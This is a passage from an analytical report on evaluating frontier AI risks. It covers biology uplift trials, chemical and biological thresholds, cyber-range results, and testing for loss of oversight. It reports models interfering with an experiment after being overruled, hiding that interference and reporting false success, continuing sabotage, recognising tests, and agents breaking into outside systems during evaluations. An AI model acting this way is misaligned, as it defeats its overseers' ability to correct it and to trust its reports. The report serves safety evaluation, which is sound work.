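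*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence in any case because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial lends this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells unaided, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But 71 of the group's 76 members did not complete the core sequence, even though the trial spared them the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

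### Trials of last year's models

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about eight months after their participants started work. By METR's count, four new frontier models appeared during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so the results of a trial like this will almost always describe models that users have already replaced with newer ones. No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have been published since, so the systems of late 2026 lack a comparable test.

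This objection applies more to some results than to others. If an old model gave people substantial uplift, a more capable successor probably would too, so that result stays useful, but a finding of no substantial uplift soon goes out of date. The comparison group's results also stay useful for longer than the model group's. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how much novices could do with the internet alone, and the 6.6% result is now a starting point for planning the next trial.

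METR proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quick tests that companies run on every model still predict what people can do with it. A company would release a model based on the quick tests, then tighten its safeguards if the next trial showed that they were too weak. This works only if the company can withdraw the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights. Even if it can, a delay of a few months may be too long if the possible harm is severe enough.

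Money is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. METR notes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. That helps when a trial measures what people can do with the best models available, as this one did. But comparing models requires a separate group for each, and with success rates this low, each group would need hundreds of people.

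Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift between trials. Analysts would fit an equation relating the uplift found in past trials to the models' benchmark scores, then enter a new model's scores and run a trial only if the predicted uplift exceeds a set level. There is too little data to do this yet, since their table contains only nine uplift ratios, from four kinds of task and mostly from small groups. Benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum also can't predict further increases in uplift. The method will become more practical if developers start running comparable trials and publishing the results.

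Rodriguez and colleagues' work suggests a cheaper stopgap, comparing the advice participants received with a newer model's advice in the same situation. If the newer model corrects the errors that stopped people, the old negative result no longer applies to it. The comparison can't show how many more people would have succeeded, because people who get past one step may still fail at a later one.

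### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's framework separates help for people with little training from help for experts. The first threshold, CB-1, covers existing weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did, made by groups with moderate resources and expert backing.

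Most of the evidence that models are at or above CB-1 consists of failures to show that they are below it. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds, and it added protections as a precaution. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating for biology as a precaution that year.

Anthropic has since required the same protections for any model that automated tests show to be at least about as capable as Opus 4. It saves uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections, which is why the trial result in its February 2026 assessment of Opus 4.6 came from a trial of Opus 4. This is a sensible use of an expensive test, because a trial of a stronger model would be unlikely to change the decision. But nobody then learns how much uplift the strongest models provide. According to Anthropic's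 *Transparency Hub*, by September 2026 the company was also treating Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

Anthropic says its uncertainty about the real risk is significant. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the tests use stand-ins.

Placing a model below CB-2 is harder, because testers have no existing weapon or established procedure to build a test around. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups working on novel weapons, and called the risk low but substantially uncertain. Later that year, in a small trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the model, about 1.7 times the 0.37 scored without it, though none of their plans was fully workable.

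For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic relied mainly on a few experts, who found that the model still lacked strategic judgement and did not produce expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Only three experts assessed its help with chemical weapons. If each independently had an even chance of noticing a dangerous ability, all three would miss it one time in eight. The chemical evidence is thinner partly because Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It expects that a chemical catastrophe would take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to intervene.

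Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in 2026, while models were approaching the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold once referred to AI that could "significantly help" such groups and now refers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. That is hard to accept, because the company also says that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant groups without meeting the new threshold, and on a plain reading such a model might have met the old one.

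The new wording is easier to test against, because an evaluator can compare a model's work with a specialist's on a defined task, whereas "significantly" has no agreed meaning. But it leaves a wide gap between CB-1 and CB-2, where a model could save an expert team months of work without triggering CB-2. A designer could add an early-warning threshold in that gap, such as the model matching specialists on a set number of the tasks that such a team now has to recruit someone to do. The company should also test models against both wordings for a while, so that readers can see what difference the change made.

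### Why nuclear and radiological tests depend on governments

Much of the expertise behind nuclear weapons is classified, so a company's staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct or whether the model has worked out something secret from public sources. Writing a good answer key could itself break the law. Governments have to write the tests, or at least grade them, because they have cleared specialists and secure facilities and know which steps are hardest for an attacker and how well controls on nuclear and radioactive materials work. They may tell the company only whether a model passed, in which case the framework should record who ran the test and what the company will do if the model fails.

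## Testing for cyberattack capability

Evaluators can let a model attack a copy of a company's network from beginning to end, but they can't let volunteers make a biological weapon. A program can score the attack, for example by checking whether the model has obtained a password that it could only have found by taking over a certain machine. The evaluators can then repeat the attack on a fresh copy. In late 2026, a successful run on one of the hardest simulated networks cost a few hundred dollars, whereas the largest laboratory trial of biological uplift cost $1.9 million.

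An organization's defenders are harder to reproduce in a test than its software. A real hospital has staff or contractors who look for intruders and disconnect infected machines, but most published tests have had nobody in that role. A high score is also ambiguous, because the same skill can help a criminal find a flaw or help a defender find and repair it.

These tests need strong containment because models have acted outside their instructions during some of them. In October 2026, three US agencies advised organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in a test's set-up, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies' recommended precautions include discarding each machine after one use and using a monitored gateway that lets an agent reach only approved addresses.

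### Single challenges, task length and whole attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has used three indicators of hacking ability.

| Indicator | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success on single challenges, by difficulty | The model breaks into one target and retrieves a hidden "flag" | Combining many skills in a long operation |
| Length of task completed at 80% reliability | The model solves tasks of that length, in a human expert's time, four times out of five | The same, and the result depends on how well evaluators timed the experts |
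| Completion of a simulated network attack | The model takes over a whole network | Defenders, unless the evaluator adds them |

Single challenges cost little to run and show which skills a model lacks, so they are good for screening. AISI sorts them into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Such tests now go out of date quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years become saturated in months.

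The second indicator puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale. Analysts commonly fit a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for a task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the model reaches 80% reliability at *h*/4. The eight-hour threshold in METR's draft framework, which uses 50% reliability, would then correspond to two hours at 80%, so a framework has to state the reliability along with the task length.

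In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task AI models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8 times a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second, so a company that relied on the older estimate would have tested too rarely. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, using 50% reliability.

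Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and came close to the limit of what the test could measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap on computing effort.

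The cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps results comparable over the years but understates what models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and expects models to improve further with more. A framework could use capped scores to track the trend and uncapped runs to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Saturation also makes models harder to compare. Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous, but sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The matching scores could mean the models were equally capable, or the tasks were too easy to separate them.

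The third indicator uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. This test comes closest to the hospital extortion scenario, where the key step is getting from one infected machine to the backups.

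Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise the completion rate over 32 steps. If a model had one try at each step and the same independent chance of success, it would need a 96.3% chance per step to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. Real steps differ, and a model can often retry, but the arithmetic explains why the completion rate can stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps without ever finishing, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish.

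### Three successes in ten runs

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs in AISI's April tests. A later checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development) completed it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The difference between the two checkpoints' results does not necessarily mean that the later one was twice as good.

The 95% interval for each result runs from the lowest true success rate that could plausibly have produced it to the highest. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This gives:

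- 3 of 10: 7% to 65%
- 6 of 10: 26% to 88%

The intervals overlap widely, but that alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, chance would divide the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The results are therefore only weak evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5's score doesn't show that it equalled the earlier checkpoint either, because each could have had a true rate anywhere between 7% and 65%.

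Results on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", are further evidence that the later checkpoint was better. It solved the range in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial site, but the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each model to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one (80% power at 5% significance). Two models solved a harder range in late 2026, and the cheaper one had a median cost of $168 a run. At that price, the 84 runs needed to compare two models would cost about $14,000, which is affordable for software testing.

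Safety decisions often don't require that comparison, because three successes show that the model can complete the attack, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

### A network with no planted way in

The builders of a cyber range usually plant weaknesses in it so that a solution exists. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, its hardest range. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes how three OpenAI models did on it. Leaving out planted weaknesses makes the test closer to a real attack, but it also makes failure harder to interpret, because evaluators can't be sure that a way in exists until some model gets in.

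Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research systems. AISI built it with a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The models had to obtain the credential of the research system's main administrator without any hints.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even with so few runs, the 95% intervals put the true success rate above 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and above 72% for GPT-6 Astra. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's figure to about 62%, so evaluators should decide before testing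 how to treat such runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The outlet also reports that AISI's forecasts had been too slow, though AISI had repeatedly revised them during the year.

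AISI misconfigured a router in the test, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no login details. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but not whether they could have got that far alone. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting from both inside and outside the network.

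Other simplifications favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates. But the network had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems, which probably made the attack harder than usual. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the network may have been more secure than those of many companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

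### What defenders would change

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to investigate alerts or respond. The lack of a team matters more for a slow attack, which staff would have more time to notice. With a made-up 5% chance each hour that staff notice and stop the intruder, a 15.4-hour attack would go unstopped about 45% of the time (0.95^15.4), and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time. Detection also depends on what the intruder does, since a single conspicuous action can reveal an intruder sooner than hours of quiet work. Evaluators should therefore record both the time taken and every action that would have raised an alert, even if nobody responds during the test.

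Getting past defences also seems to be improving more slowly than other skills. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% on evasion, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. An average over all three skills would have hidden the weak result on evasion, the skill that matters most against a watchful target. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it didn't succeed against fully hardened ones.

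Adding defenders to a cyber range would make it more realistic but less repeatable. Human teams get tired, learn between runs and cost far more than software. An automated defender would behave consistently but might miss things a good analyst would catch. A workable compromise is to run many attacks against automated defences, then a few against people to check whether the automated result holds.

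Range tests also don't fully establish uplift, which is how much a model could help a human attacker, and Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure it. A person has little to add to a model that can complete an attack alone, but when a model fails alone, a criminal might still supply the one step it can't do. The evaluator would need a trial with people to test for this.

### Attack and defence use the same skill

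Testing whether a model can find software flaws cannot show whether its users want to exploit or repair them. During OpenAI's own tests, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI then began reporting them to the software's maintainers, according to Fortune (2026). A criminal could have used the same discovery to cause harm.

The real-world effect of a model's hacking ability depends partly on whether defenders fix flaws before attackers use them. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A company designing a framework can't assume that they will, or that withholding its model will keep the ability from others for long. In July 2026, AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between the leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, had shrunk from the six to ten months it had measured for models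 released in early and mid-2025.

Crossing a capability threshold should trigger a decision about who gets the model and with what protections, rather than an automatic ban. Evaluators can inform that decision by testing how well the model fixes software flaws as well as how well it exploits them. If it is much better at exploiting them, early access gives defenders less of an advantage.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

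OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model can do this by automating either complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations.

OpenAI's "Critical" level also has two criteria, and a model needs to meet only one. Either it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

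As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, according to the model's system card. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, received the same rating. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased Astra because of the model's strong results in preliminary tests. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and restricted access to its full hacking abilities.

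OpenAI's evidence included ExploitBench, a test it built from 20 high-severity vulnerabilities. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used the two unknown flaws that Fortune describes. Finding these flaws is stronger evidence than a higher score, because no model can have memorised an unpublished flaw. Still, two flaws fall short of "many" critical systems. Zero Energy tests the second route more directly, since the Astra models received a general goal and worked out their own way in, but AISI published that result three months after OpenAI made its decision.

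How to interpret the evidence also depends on what "hardened" means. AISI used the word for a network with no security team, while Irregular saw no success against targets it considered fully hardened. The word is as open to disagreement as Microsoft's "meaningful uplift". A clearer threshold would specify the target's security updates, monitoring and response team, and the success rate needed to meet it. Until the threshold is clearer, it is safer to rate a model Critical when the evidence is uncertain, though this keeps some defenders from using it.

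### The secret American tests

The US government has its own programme for testing AI models' hacking ability. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set it up with other agencies. They had to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

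Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose partners to receive early access, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. Thirty days would be plenty of time for repeated range attacks that take a day or two each, but the review could be much shorter.

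The order gives officials no power to license models or block their release, but the government can restrict models in other ways. In June it used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and made the company strengthen security before the models returned, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A developer might therefore worry that a voluntary test could lead to compulsory restrictions.

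Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that US officials completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities by their deadline. They disclosed neither the metrics nor a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but didn't say which companies had joined.

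Officials also reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* bases this account on unnamed sources quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because published tasks could end up in training data and detailed results could help attackers. It is less clear why the government has to hide the type of test, the success rate that makes a model "covered" or the number of runs. AISI publishes run counts, costs and even its set-up errors, so outsiders can work out how much its results prove. The American programme could release similar information while keeping the tasks classified.

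## Testing for loss of oversight

When the model itself may cause the harm, evaluators need to know both whether it could do damaging things and whether it would do them without being asked.

Loss of oversight means that people can no longer notice, correct or stop what an AI system does. AI companies look for it first in their own work, because they give models wide access to code and experiments. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using such access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including holding back effort on safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of future models, and escaping to run on outside computers. It also counts models without a lasting plan, such as those that pursue a dangerous goal only in some situations or make an innocent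 mistake when the stakes are high.

### "It cannot" and "it does not"

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't escape correction, or because it wouldn't try. In February 2026, Anthropic used both arguments for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It made four claims:

- Earlier models and the company's training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
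- Tests had found no such goals.
- The model wasn't able to undermine those tests.
- The model had limited ability to carry out long software projects or to reason without leaving a readable record.

Together they form a simple safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

The third claim matters most, because a model that can recognise a test and behave well until it ends will pass. The argument that a model doesn't try to undermine oversight therefore depends partly on showing what it cannot do, and both arguments weaken as models improve. Later in 2026, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. The developer of such a model can no longer say much about what it cannot do, and has to argue that it doesn't try, using tests that a more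 capable model is probably better at recognising.

Companies may reduce human review as models improve. Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex work and people check their work closely. It considered sabotage highly plausible if models do large technical projects with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and how well the company monitors them.

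Tests can't show that sabotage is rare enough when agents do a very large number of tasks. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a year and attempt sabotage in 1 task in 100,000, and monitors miss a fifth of the attempts. Two attempts a year would then go unnoticed. To show with 95% confidence that the sabotage rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 runs without a single attempt, and the runs would have to resemble the real work. Propensity tests can find frequent failures, but for rare ones a company also needs monitoring and limits on access.

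When Anthropic wrote its February report, it didn't know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside party's systems during a cyber evaluation in January. It found the transcript only in August. The incident doesn't refute the rating, which was for a later version of the model, but it shows that the finding that "tests had found no such goals" depends on which transcripts someone has read.

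### What to measure

No single indicator covers both a model's ability to escape oversight and its inclination to do so. Evaluators therefore still use the ability tests for hacking and long software tasks, and add indicators of how the model behaves when it can choose its own actions.

| Indicator | What evaluators record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | Share of runs in which the model goes beyond its task or permissions | Vague instructions make the boundary debatable |
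| Deception | Share of runs in which the model's report conflicts with what it did | A model can mislead by leaving things out |
| Sabotage of assigned work | Share of runs in which the model secretly makes the work fail | Sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake |
| Evaluation awareness | How often the model mentions a test, and how well it can tell tests from real use | A model may recognise a test without mentioning it |
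| Readability of reasoning | How many more bad actions a monitor catches when it can read the model's reasoning | The reasoning may be incomplete or wrong |
| Incidents and near-misses | Number per million tasks in use, by severity | The count depends on how hard the company looks |

Evaluators need a definition before they can count the last indicator. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published one for the training and evaluation of what they call super intelligence (SI) agents. According to National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that falls short of an incident but carries an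 imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies don't count the result as a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for measuring the model's own inclinations, because following a planted instruction shows how easily outsiders can mislead the model rather than what it does unprompted. But the victim suffers the same harm either way, so a company should log both kinds of incident and report them separately.

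According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents before release, often with reduced safeguards. Their definition leaves "significant" to judgement, and counts of unauthorised actions vary widely. A Mitiga executive found roughly 30 accounts of such actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, but estimated the true number at more than 80.

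The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how it searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After discovering a fourth by other means, it scanned about 481 million. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A company that reports "no incidents" should therefore say how many transcripts it searched and whether its search could find incidents the company already knew about.

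### Automated audits with Petri

A person can't easily hold thousands of long conversations with a model, so in October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses other models to do it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an improved version.

An audit starts with a "seed instruction", in which a researcher describes a situation and the behaviour to look for. For example, a model might discover private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. Researchers try each draft of the instruction on a few models, read the transcripts and revise it. Older models misbehave more readily, so they are useful at this stage for checking whether a scenario can draw out the behaviour at all.

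A second model, the auditor, then simulates the tested model's entire environment by writing the background instructions, the user's messages and the output of any tools. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or mentions a test. In version 2.0, a classifier checks each of the auditor's turns and requests a rewrite of any that look implausible.

Other models score the finished transcripts for behaviours such as deceiving users and cooperating with misuse. Anthropic ran each of 181 seed instructions with two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each tested model. Three judges scored each transcript, producing 1,086 sets of scores per model. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because a model's average depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

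Rewinding a conversation creates branches, and the measured rate of test awareness depends on how they are counted. Suppose a conversation has three branches, and the tested model mentions a test in the first two but not the last. The rate is 100% if one aware branch is enough, 67% as an average over branches, and 0% if only the last branch counts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports all three. A framework should specify before testing which measure it will use.

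Petri is good at finding behaviour that nobody had seen in a particular model. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used it to simulate an AI company where a model is the main research agent on a project. The model has objected to an experiment, but the manager has decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted the change only when the manager asked direct questions.

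Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, and it did so once. Many blocked or altered the experiment but told the team, as Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs. Evaluators should record open refusal, open interference and hidden interference separately, because a manager can reverse a disclosed intervention, but a hidden one leaves the team trusting a false result.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking models. A model that hid nothing in 20 runs could still have a true rate of hiding things of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may mean only that nobody looked for a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

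### AISI's simulations of sabotaged research

AISI started from one threat scenario, in which a model working as a research assistant at an AI company undermines safety research. Souly and colleagues built the tests on Petri, but they fixed the tools and background instructions in advance to imitate Anthropic's internal use of its programming agent, Claude Code. Without these constraints, Petri's auditor had sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results.

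Each scenario combines four choices:

- the purpose of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves
- the activity, such as producing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the model that is doing it
- whether the model works alone or with a user

Changing one part of the test scenario at a time shows which parts affect the model's behaviour. For example, AISI can replace the safety research with ordinary mathematics work, or remove the threat to the model, and see whether the behaviour changes.

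AISI checked how realistic the simulation was. It took records of its own staff using Claude Code, ran similar tasks through the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated transcript from each pair of real and simulated ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, which suggests that models recognised them more from the nature of the task than from the simulated setting.

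A model then grades each transcript for sabotage, and people review what it flags. The first round covered Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. AISI found no sabotage, and every flagged transcript that people checked was a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often openly refused the work, which isn't sabotage but leaves fewer runs in which sabotage could have happened.

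UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round that expanded the suite to 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage, this time in Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Even 297 independent runs without sabotage would be consistent with a true sabotage rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 attempts in a million tasks.

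AISI also added a continuation test. Another model begins a sabotage attempt, and the tested model takes over partway through, as if the earlier work were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, its reasoning didn't match its output to users in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

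Continuing someone else's sabotage is weaker evidence of danger than starting it, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how closely the two are related. The test is still useful because one model may well take over another's work in a real company, and because a test on which models score differently can reveal changes that wouldn't show up if every model scored zero.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluators measure evaluation awareness in two ways. They count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, and they ask it directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. In the first AISI round, Souly and colleagues got these unprompted rates:

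| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

Finding no sabotage is weaker evidence of safety when the model mentions a test in some of the runs. If evaluators find no sabotage in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1.0%. Sonnet 4.5 would mention a test in 36.3% of those runs, and discarding them leaves 191 runs and raises the bound to 1.6%. For Opus 4.5 Preview, 249 runs remain and the bound is 1.2%.

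That correction is small, and it's optimistic because it assumes that a model recognises a test only when it mentions one. Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but when AISI asked, it was slightly better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use. Its lower rate may therefore not mean that it recognised fewer tests. If a model recognised every scenario and behaved well for that reason, 300 clean runs would be no evidence of how it behaves in real use. In the later round, all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

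Making tests more realistic helps somewhat. With more plausible scenarios and the classifier, Petri 2.0 reduced awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, enough to lower a rate of 30% to about 16%. But Anthropic developed these changes by checking whether models voiced suspicion, and had no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced unspoken suspicion. Researchers have since begun to study unspoken suspicion directly, for example in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

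For realism, Anthropic made the opportunities for misconduct in its tests less obvious, and some models missed them. A model that misses an opportunity gets the same clean score as one that notices it and declines, so evaluators should record whether the model noticed.

Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed, because a scenario about sabotaging safety research has to involve safety research. Souly and colleagues argue that such clues weaken the test less than they seem to. If the same task would also make the model suspicious in real work, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour there. The argument doesn't cover clues that appear only in tests, such as a user who talks like a machine.

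Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8. A model may also treat harmful actions as acceptable because it believes the setting is fake. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour would be worse. A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can also do real damage, as happened in 2026.

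### The 2026 incidents as a check on the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

That month Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, and later it added the one from January. In all four, the company had told the model that it had no internet access, which was untrue because of a set-up error. The outcomes were:

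- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database.
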